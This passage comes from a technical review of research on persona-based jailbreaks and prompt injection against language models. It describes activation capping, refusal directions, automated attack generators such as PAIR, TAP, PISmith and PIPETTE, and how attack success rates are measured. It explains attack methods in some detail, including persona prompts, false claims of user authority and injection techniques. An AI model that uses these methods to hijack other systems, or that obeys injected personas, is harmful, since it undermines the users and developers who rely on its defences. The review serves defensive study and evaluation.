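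In a larger test, they paired all 275 roles with ten innocuous questions, for a total of 2,750 opening exchanges. They measured the model's position on the axis during the innocuous answer, then asked 440 harmful questions after each opening. Openings that put the model further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, which account for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, but the new persona's traits also affect its behavior.

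To test whether the position causes the behaviour or only correlates with it, Lu and colleagues also changed the position directly. They took 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and harmful questions from an earlier set of jailbreaks. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. Steering the models towards the assistant end reduced the rate substantially, mostly without producing refusals. After steering, Llama, cast as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

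Constant steering also affects responses that were already normal. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the hidden state $h$ falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length one, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the position $\langle h, v\rangle$ is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes; if it is below, the rule moves the hidden state just far enough to reach $\tau$. The best setting put $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions across all the role-play and normal responses, which is close to the assistant's average, and capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

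Capping cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models showed no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so capping didn't work by making them less capable. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the broker role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

This is the best evidence that leaving the default persona helps cause harmful compliance. The size of the effect is less certain, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best one on the same kinds of test they report. The 60% figure may therefore be somewhat optimistic. About two-fifths of the harmful responses remained with capping. The three models were neither frontier nor reasoning models, and the capping results cover only two of them.

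### Refusal as a separate direction

A persona might also affect refusal without moving the model far from the assistant. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a persona vector for compliance from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that earlier work had linked to refusal, so adding it didn't simply subtract the refusal signal. It was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis (cosine 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen), so a model could become far more compliant while remaining about as assistant-like as before.

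Zhong and Li then removed only the component along the persona vector. Their headline result is that refusals returned to 96.8% after removal at layer 20, but they had just added the vector at that layer, so the step largely undid their own change. Removal at layer 22 is a better test, because by then the model had processed the altered hidden states through two more layers. Refusals returned to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Qwen showed the same pattern, with refusals at 75.7% after removing the persona component and 32.3% after removing a random direction. Unlike in Mogford's patching experiment, random changes did not work as well as the targeted one.

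Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona keeps the model from expressing it. Adding the refusal direction back late in the network partly restored refusals, but adding it early didn't. Their conclusion is plausible for the two small models they tested, though they injected a vector instead of using a persona prompt. The vector came from prompts that told the model to be compliant, so it may represent a readiness to comply more than a character.

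A low refusal rate also didn't mean a high rate of harmful answers. With the vector added, 42% of Llama's responses bypassed the refusal, and 56% were incoherent or leaked only part of the requested information.

### Persona prompts on later models

Lu and colleagues took their jailbreaks from *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023). Persona modulation means choosing a character likely to go along with a particular harmful request and prompting the model to become that character. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts for 43 categories of harm, and collected 1,935 responses from each target model. With these prompts, the share of responses judged harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude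 2. The automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful responses, so the true rates were probably higher.

Developers have since made such prompts harder to use in at least some products. In a 2026 version of their paper, Collu and colleagues say that they couldn't reproduce the 2023 attack because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. Their own attack gave the model a long fictional biography, then told it in a later message to act as that person. It obtained dangerous information from GPT-4.1-mini for all 40 of their questions. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, but with only two questions each. These results suggest that the developers had blocked a familiar form of the attack, but the models could still take on a harmful persona.

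Studies that count refusals tend to report large effects. *PersonaHate* (2026) asked three models for hateful text, using 3,400 prompts with a persona and 3,400 without. Adding the persona lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude-3-Haiku. The study counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so a model that evaded the request in other words would count as complying.

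Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, searched automatically for persona prompts that produced few refusals and tested the best on 520 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of its answers judged harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. GPT-4o's refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, and its harmful answers rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. The persona replaced open refusals with polite evasions, but it did make other attacks stronger. Against GPT-4o-mini, one method that disguises a request as innocuous succeeded on 48.1% of the requests on its own and on 68.1% with the persona added.

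Models can also leave the default persona when nobody is attacking them. Lu and colleagues found that their three models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations of up to 15 turns but drifted from it in emotional and philosophical ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer agentic coding sessions across 23 frontier models from ten organisations. Some drifted strongly and others hardly at all, and being a reasoning model didn't predict how much a model drifted. A one-time "anchor" largely restored the assistant's manner. The study measured changes in identity and tone, which don't necessarily lead to harmful compliance, but it suggests that the default persona can still shift in newer and larger models.

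### Whose words count and which conduct fits

False authority and a new persona can produce the same output in different ways. When a passage falsely claims to come from the user, the model still acts as a summariser, but it prints 4721 because it treats the passage as a user's request. A new persona changes the role the model is playing, so a model told it is a number-displaying machine prints 4721 because that is what such a machine does.

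Most of the persona studies can't separate the two, because they gave the persona real authority. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues put their persona prompts in the system message, a highly trusted channel, and Shah and colleagues did the same for GPT-4 and Vicuna. The bread page has no such authority, so the figures from these studies don't show how often a persona placed there would succeed.

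Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same villainous persona in either the user's message or the system message. It succeeded on none of the 32 requests when placed in the user's message, and on 53% when placed in the system message. For that prompt on that model, the persona had an effect only when it carried the system message's authority. A single prompt on a 2023 model can't establish a general rule, but the result shows why an evaluator should vary persona and authority separately.

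One passage on the bread page can use both, for example by posing as a new message from the user and saying that the summariser is now a number display. If it succeeds, the evaluator needs three control passages to tell which part caused the success. All four passages should make the same demand for 4721, be about the same length, appear at the same place in the page and keep their genuine tool tag.

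| Passage | Claims to come from the user? | Assigns a persona? |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | Yes | Number display |
| Authority without persona | Yes | No |
| Persona without authority | No | Number display |
| Neither | No | No |

The last passage contains only a request for the number. Some models will follow any instruction they find in a page, and without this passage, an evaluator would attribute their compliance to the persona or the claim.

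Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bare request succeeds in 5% of attempts, the persona alone in 20%, the claim alone in 30% and the full attack in 60%. Added to the 5% baseline, the separate gains of 15 and 25 points predict 45%, so the two parts seem to reinforce each other. But success rates can't exceed 100%, and analysts often compare odds instead. A model for this is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + \beta_A A + \beta_{PA} P A,$$

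where $p$ is the probability of success, $P$ is 1 if the passage assigns the persona, and $A$ is 1 if it makes the false claim. The last coefficient, $\beta_{PA}$, measures reinforcement. If it were zero, the separate effects would predict 67% for the full attack, slightly more than the 60% observed. The same data therefore show reinforcement on one scale and none on the other, and an evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

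If the first four controls find an effect, two more can help explain it. One assigns an irrelevant persona, such as a gardening helper, but keeps the demand for 4721. If this works as well as the number-display persona, leaving the default persona matters more than the fit between character and task. The other labels the passage as tool output, which has no authority. If this works as well as labelling it as coming from the user, a conspicuous label may be enough to draw the model's attention to the demand.

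Even these controls can't guarantee that the effects of persona and authority are separated, because a persona may imply authority. System messages often begin by telling a model what it is, and Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models inferred a message's role partly from the kind of task it contained. A passage that assigns a persona might therefore look like a system message without claiming to be one. An evaluator could check this on an open-weight model by applying role probes to the passage and measuring the response's position on the Assistant Axis. A persona alone should move the response along the axis without making the passage look more like system or user text. The reply "4721" has too few tokens to give a reliable position, so it would be better to ask an unrelated question after the passage, as Lu and colleagues did, and measure that answer instead.

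## How is a seed prompt turned into more persuasive variants?

Attackers and researchers testing defences usually use a language model to find a passage that works as often as possible. The model rewrites a seed prompt many times, software tries each variant on the target, and the results guide the next round of rewriting. An evaluator who wants to know why a role override works can instead write a few controlled passages by hand.

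### The loop that most methods share

Suppose the seed prompt on the bread page tells the summariser that it is a number display, but the summariser doesn't follow it. The researcher records the goal, that the answer must contain 4721, separately from the prompt so that everything else about the prompt can change. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a variant from the goal and the failed prompt. Software puts the variant in the page, runs the summariser on it and passes the answer to a judge, which returns a score. The attacker model then receives the variant with its score and writes another. The loop ends when a variant succeeds or the budget runs out.

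In symbols, let $g$ be the goal, $x$ the page, $A$ the attacker model, $T$ the target and $J$ the judge. The history $H_t$ contains the prompts tried so far with their scores, starting with the seed prompt. Each round does three things:

$$p_{t+1} \sim A(g, H_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = J\big(T(x \oplus p_{t+1}),\, g\big), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{(p_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\},$$

where $\oplus$ means inserting the prompt in the page.

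The search favours whatever scores well, and the score has no term for persuasion, so the variants become more persuasive only in the sense that the target model obeys them more often. A variant could score better because it gives the model a reason to comply, because it is longer, or because it looks more like a user's message.

### Maatphor

*Maatphor* (Salem, Paverd and Köpf, 2023) is an early version of this loop, built at Microsoft for defenders. A developer who learns of a new injection often blocks only that wording, and a reworded version gets through, much as altered malware gets past antivirus software. Maatphor generates reworded versions in advance so that the developer can test a defence against them.

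Its attacker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked from seven rules. Three cover the search: improve on the existing prompt, learn from earlier scores, and avoid repeating earlier prompts. The other four cover the text of the new prompt, which must keep the goal but change the style, break from the surrounding material in a new way, use wording that displaces the target's existing instructions, and take the form of a command. None of the rules requires the prompt to include reasons why the target should comply.

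The target agent, also running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, read web-page files and either summarised them or answered a question about them. Maatphor inserted each variant at several places in a file, some visible on the page and some in hidden comments. By default, it ran each variant five times.

Salem and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. String matching looks for words that a successful answer should contain, or words that it shouldn't. This would suit the 4721 example, although a refusal that repeats the number would count as a success. For goals with no fixed wording, they used similarity scoring. They collected up to 20 example answers from successful attacks and the same number from unsuccessful ones, and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A new answer's score is the share of successes among its $k$ nearest examples:

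$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(o)} \mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ is a successful example}\,].$$

With five neighbours and five runs, a score of 72% means that 18 of 25 neighbours were successes, not that the attack worked in 72% of attempts.

| Goal | Scoring | Seed prompt | Best variant, automatic score | Best variant, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny that Einstein won a Nobel prize | String matching | 0% | 60% | 60% |
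| Deny that Einstein won a Nobel prize | Similarity | 0% | 72% | 80% |
| Add a fraudulent link | String matching | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Talk like a pirate | Similarity | 0% | 68% | 80% |

All three goals reached 60% or more within 40 iterations. The pirate goal is the closest to a role override. The hand-checked figures count successes in only five runs, so 60% means three successes, and the rates are very uncertain.

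The seed prompts came from earlier work by Greshake and colleagues, so a seed that scored 0% may have been a poor fit for this target rather than a bad attack. Part of Maatphor's work was adapting known attacks to a new system.

The fraud result also depended on how the researchers stated the goal. When Maatphor extracted the goal from the seed prompt automatically, no variant scored above 20%. A goal the researchers wrote themselves did no better. After they rephrased it slightly, the best variant reached 100%. Their rewording was part of the search, but a count of 40 iterations leaves out their failed attempts.

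Salem and colleagues ran each task three times with scores returned to the attacker model and three times without. The runs with this feedback produced many more effective variants.

### Refinement, trees and attackers with identities

Other methods use the same loop but search more widely. PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, treats the search as a conversation in which the attacker model reads the target's reply to one prompt before writing the next. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), by Mehrotra and colleagues, follows several lines of revision at once. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, describe one round of it:

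1. The attacker model writes several variants of each prompt it has kept.
2. A filter discards variants that have lost sight of the goal.
3. The target answers the rest, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10.
4. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and drops the others.

The search stops at the first score of 10. With the settings Morasso and colleagues used (three variants per prompt, ten prompts kept and ten rounds), it can query the target at most 249 times for one goal. Most searches stopped well before that.

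Researchers can also tell the attacker model which tactics to try. In 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues proposed giving it a persuasion taxonomy, a list of the ways people persuade one another. The attacker model can then rewrite the same request as, for example, an appeal to expert opinion.

Morasso and colleagues' method, PCAP, combines tactics with invented personas for the attacker rather than the target. One language model invents each persona, such as a curious student or a domain expert, with a biography and a way of speaking. Another model restates the goal as something that person might want. Each persona then gets its own TAP search and two "strategy cards" from a set of twelve, which includes persuasion, role-play, misspellings and encoded text. The standard version runs six personas in parallel.

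The PCAP experiments used 50 harmful requests, with gpt-oss-120b as the target and five attacker models. These were jailbreaks, so the results show how the search behaves but not how often its prompts would succeed when placed in a web page. The success rates below are the share of requests for which at least one prompt succeeded.

| Attacker model | TAP, success | TAP, queries per goal | PCAP, success | PCAP, queries per goal |
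|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 97.3% | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 98.7% | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 98.0% | 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 30 | 100% | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 53 | 99.3% | 99 |

PCAP looks much stronger, but it had six searches for each goal where TAP had one. Suppose that TAP with Llama had a 57.7% chance on every goal and ran six times independently. At least one run would succeed on

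$$1 - (1 - 0.577)^6 \approx 99.4\%$$

of goals, which is more than PCAP achieved. Real goals differ in difficulty, and one that defeats the first run will often defeat the next five, so six real runs would do worse than this. But extra tries could account for a large part of the gain.

Morasso and colleagues projected TAP's performance over six runs, instead of running it six times, from the best ratio of successful prompts to queries that it had achieved with any attacker model. PCAP with Llama beat that projection and PCAP with Mixtral roughly matched it. With the two Granite models, PCAP became less efficient as the researchers added personas, because the number of queries rose while the number of successful prompts levelled off.

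A further experiment tested the cards and personas separately. Adding strategy cards to ordinary TAP, without personas, raised Llama's success rate by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 for the full method. Adding personas without cards mainly produced more successful prompts per goal. The cards don't add parallel searches, so this is better evidence that the content of the variants matters. However, it supports using a variety of tactics, most of which have little to do with persuasion.

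Another reason for caution is that gpt-oss-120b scored its own answers. Its agreement with one human annotator was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Training the attacker model

PAIR and TAP start over for each new goal. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights, so the trained model can write a working passage for a new page on the first attempt. This shifts computation from each attack to the training run.

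Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain the usual procedure, an algorithm called GRPO. The attacker model writes a group of $K$ passages for the same task. Each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the target does what the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes how much better each passage did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes passages with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one passage in 16 succeeds, its value is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

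Nearly every early attempt against a well-defended target fails. According to Yin and colleagues, the attacker model then copies the few passages that worked, its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it finds anything generally effective. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this problem by training against an undefended model and a defended one together, so some attempts succeed from the start.

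PISmith makes two other changes. It adds a bonus for varied word choice when variety falls below a set level, and the bonus is larger while successes are rare. It also multiplies the value of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = \begin{cases} 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\dfrac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} & \text{if } \bar r < \tau, \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so that a rare success counts for up to $\gamma_{\max}$ times as much (5, for example). Once the average reward reaches the threshold $\tau$, training returns to normal.

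Yin and colleagues used PISmith to train a four-billion-parameter model on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. They tested it on 13 datasets against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. PISmith succeeded in 87% of single attempts, and in essentially every test case at least one of ten attempts worked. When they ran the rival methods themselves, RL-Hammer succeeded in 48% of single attempts, PAIR in 16% and TAP in 11%. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5%. PISmith's success rate fell to 9% without the variety bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes.

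They also report that PISmith needed fewer total queries to the target than the search methods. The totals depend on how many pages the attacker wants to hit, because training happens once, while a search has to be repeated for every page. PAIR and TAP were designed for jailbreaks, and the researchers who adapted them for this comparison were proposing a competing method, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

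Broader training helped further. With 300 examples from three datasets, the rate for single attempts rose from 87% to 99%.

### Many successes, few techniques

A search that rewards only success gives little reward for finding a new technique once one works. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, saw this with a different kind of search, which explored the behaviour of a GPT-4o-mini agent from many starting points. Without a filter blocking suspicious text, the number of distinct attack types levelled off at four with about 20 search agents. Using 100 agents raised the number of attacks to 54 but added no new types.

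The search's results also depended heavily on chance. Bhatt and colleagues compared two configurations using five random seeds each (a random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and is unrelated to the seed prompt). The runs raised between 0 and 16 alerts, and neither configuration was consistently better. Across the study, 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms. Most of the study's other comparisons used only one random seed, so this variation between runs makes them unreliable.

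Loss of variety matters most to developers, who use successful attacks as training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a method that finds more attacks gives developers better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against an undefended Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs, each made up of a user's request and something an attacker wanted the agent to do instead. They kept every passage that succeeded at any point during training.

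PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and hijacked the agent on 68.75% of the task pairs. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and hijacked it on 33.39%, even though its settings produced twice as many trial passages (about 32,000 against 16,000).

He and colleagues then retrained the agent on each collection. In one version, they used supervised fine-tuning to train it to act on a contaminated page as it would on the clean one. In another, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They repeated everything with Llama-3.1-8B.

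The test used 40 new task pairs and three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the target's chat format. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that mutates and recombines passages, are adaptive, and each had about 250 attempts per task pair. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, as a share of the 40 task pairs. The last column is for the authors' own method.

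| Retrained model | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the top row, the agent retrained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 19 task pairs, compared with 11 for the other agent. Llama agents retrained on the larger collection were also hijacked more often, but only by one task pair in one comparison and two in the other. With supervised training on Qwen, the agent retrained on the larger collection was hijacked on one fewer task pair.

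The striking result comes from a single comparison on a small sample. If the two results in the top row came from independent samples, a 95% interval for the 20-point difference would run from about −1 to 41 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. He and colleagues also chose the 40 task pairs from those on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen, so 47.5% is a stress-test result, not an estimate of how often the agent would fail in general.

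The two agents also differed in usefulness. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 54.6%. An agent that completes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions, which could explain part of the gap in attack success. But PISmith's collection for Qwen was two-thirds larger and gave no clear advantage under either kind of training, which counts against the assumption that more successful attacks make better training data. The Llama results are weak evidence either way, because PISmith's collection for Llama was only about 7% larger.

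He and his colleagues think this is because many of the attacks used the same technique in different words. PISmith's bonus rewards varied word choice and weakens once the attacker starts succeeding. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding passages for differing from one another, but found that the attacker model could earn the reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To compare techniques instead of wording, they had a language model describe how each successful passage redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into embeddings and collected them in a matrix $X$. They then looked for a small set of basic techniques $D$ that could reproduce all the descriptions in combination:

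$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}.$$

The first term is small when combinations of the basic techniques match the descriptions well. The second penalises combinations that draw on many techniques. They used 32 basic techniques, such as pretending that the current task has finished and then starting another, or presenting the attacker's objective as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

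A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the known techniques explained each new attack. If a method kept finding new techniques, its collection should have explained the unseen ChatInject attacks increasingly well during training. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score either stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine intervals.

The remedy follows from the measurement. PIPETTE gives the attacker model an additional reward,

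$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{success}} \times (1 - E),$$

where $E$ is the degree to which known techniques already explain the passage. A failed passage earns nothing, however original, and a successful copy earns almost nothing beyond the ordinary reward for success. Every 25 steps the system adds newly found techniques to the known set, so the attacker model can't live off one discovery for long. With this change the scores on ChatInject rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, and retraining on the resulting attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four rows of the table.

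PIPETTE also found the most attacks on both models, 8,299 of them on Qwen, so its better results could come partly from quantity. He et al. acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and that low variety may not be the only cause. Retraining on random samples of equal size from each collection would be a cleaner test.

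PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, it scores individual words of the agent's output by comparing how likely they would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely they would be if it had been told to obey. This avoided the loss of usefulness seen with the simpler training. Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% before any retraining. On gpt-oss-20b, the genetic search succeeded on 10% of the 40 task pairs, down from 92.5%.

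### Does persuasion cause the gain?

A variant that works where its seed prompt failed usually differs from it in several ways. It may be longer, use headings or capitals, or sit in a different part of the page. It was also selected as the best of many attempts, while the seed prompt was a single attempt. Any of these differences could raise the success rate even if the text is no more persuasive.

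The studies above don't separate these possibilities. Salem and colleagues compared variants with their seed prompts, and the others compared one attack method with another or with fixed templates. The limited evidence points away from persuasion in the ordinary sense. When Salem and colleagues had Maatphor make random style changes in about a tenth of its rewrites, the scores didn't improve. The techniques that He and colleagues describe offer no reason to comply. They misrepresent what is happening in the session, which is closer to falsely claiming authority or a new operating mode than to making an argument. Ye and colleagues found that absurd justifications in forged reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones, which is also consistent with this view.

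Persuasion could still have an effect, particularly in jailbreaks, where the prompt has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Models aren't trained to refuse to print 4721, so an argument for printing it may have little effect.

A fair test would compare persuasive variants with an equal number of neutral paraphrases. For the bread page, the attacker model would rewrite the number-display passage 40 times with reasons, appeals or urgency, and 40 times in different words without them. Both sets must keep the persona, because the aim is to measure what persuasion adds to the role override. They should also have the same range of lengths, appear at the same places in the page and get the same number of runs. A third set of runs would repeat the seed prompt unchanged, to show how much the results vary by chance.

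Feedback makes it harder to compare the neutral and persuasive sets. If the attacker model receives scores for the neutral set, it may start making those prompts persuasive because persuasion scores well. If it receives scores only for the persuasive set, the experiment compares a guided search with an unguided one. The simplest solution is to give no feedback on either set. An evaluator who wants to study the full feedback loop can give feedback on both sets and have a separate checker reject any neutral paraphrase that has gained an argument or a new claim of authority.

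Suppose the seed prompt succeeds in 5% of attempts. Neutral paraphrases average 12%, and the best reaches 40%. Persuasive variants average 15%, and the best reaches 50%. Rewording the seed prompt and selecting the best neutral paraphrase therefore raises the success rate by 35 points without any added persuasion. If a report gave only the seed prompt and the best persuasive variant, readers would see a 45-point rise and might credit all of it to persuasion. The difference between the two averages suggests that persuasion adds about three points. Comparing averages is safer because luck may have inflated the best score in each set.

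## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) can be the percentage of attempts that succeed or the percentage of goals the attacker achieves, and the percentage of goals achieved also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare these rates as though they measured the same thing.

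### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as an opinion poll estimates how a whole country would vote. The researcher has to define the quantity being estimated before anyone can judge the estimate, and the definition has four parts. The first is the population of goals, such as all the four-digit numbers an attacker might want on the bread page, of which the evaluator tries ten. The second covers the conditions, including which model runs the summariser, its settings, what the attacker knows about it and how many attempts they get. The third is the success criterion, for instance an answer consisting of the number and nothing else. The fourth is the rule for combining the attempts at each goal into a single result.

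Let $g$ be a goal drawn from the population and $r_k$ the target's answer on attempt $k$, and let $s(r, g)$ equal 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Two common versions of the quantity are then

$$R_1 = \Pr[s(r_1, g) = 1], \qquad R_K = \Pr[s(r_k, g) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le K].$$

The evaluator can't observe $s$ directly. A judge $J$ stands in for it, and the judge's mistakes become part of the estimate.

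Most published rates give the fraction of goals reached, so Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading. Names for particular versions can also be unclear. In some papers, "Top-1" means that at least one of many attempts reached the goal. In others, it means the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals, which can be biased by the selection of that prompt.

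### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Comparing the underlying quantities must make sense ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

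Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established method that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran 500 search steps and then drew one response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better. They suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of the 500 strings it had tried succeeded.

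They also reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

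Repeating a plain request many times can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and for 83% of the requests at least one response was judged a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for its best method on that model, with about 50 tries per request. It compared that figure with a baseline of 31% from a single try. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the single-try baseline made the attacks look stronger than they were.

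The same study fails the second condition. Its supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Answering the acceptable requests raises the ASR even though the model has done nothing wrong.

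### Success within K attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The figure rises only because the attacker has more chances, since the passage is equally persuasive in both cases.

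The formula holds for a single goal, but not for an average over goals unless they are equally difficult. Suppose an attacker wants ten different numbers printed, and the passage works half the time for two of them and never for the other eight. The average success rate is 10%, from which the formula gives 65% after ten attempts at each. But the attacker almost certainly gets the two easy numbers and never gets the rest, so the actual rate is about 20%. When goals differ in difficulty, the formula always overestimates the attacker's success, because further attempts at an easy goal add nothing once one has succeeded.

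*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in real data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over requests fell much more slowly because a few very hard requests kept failing. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

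An evaluator can allow for this by modelling how difficulty varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $K$ they derive

$$R_K \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha},$$

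where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means many nearly impossible goals and slow growth. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values they use in a simulation, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. The model predicts 73% after 100 attempts and needs about 1,170 to reach 90%. The simple formula, applied to the average, needs only 25.

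Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often after 15. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore not hold for an attacker who tries repeatedly.

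The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't influence later ones. PAIR and TAP break this assumption because each new prompt builds on earlier results. If $p_t$ is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - \prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-p_t)$. The $p_t$ may rise as the attacker model learns, or fall as it runs out of new approaches, so the first attempt's success rate doesn't determine the later ones.

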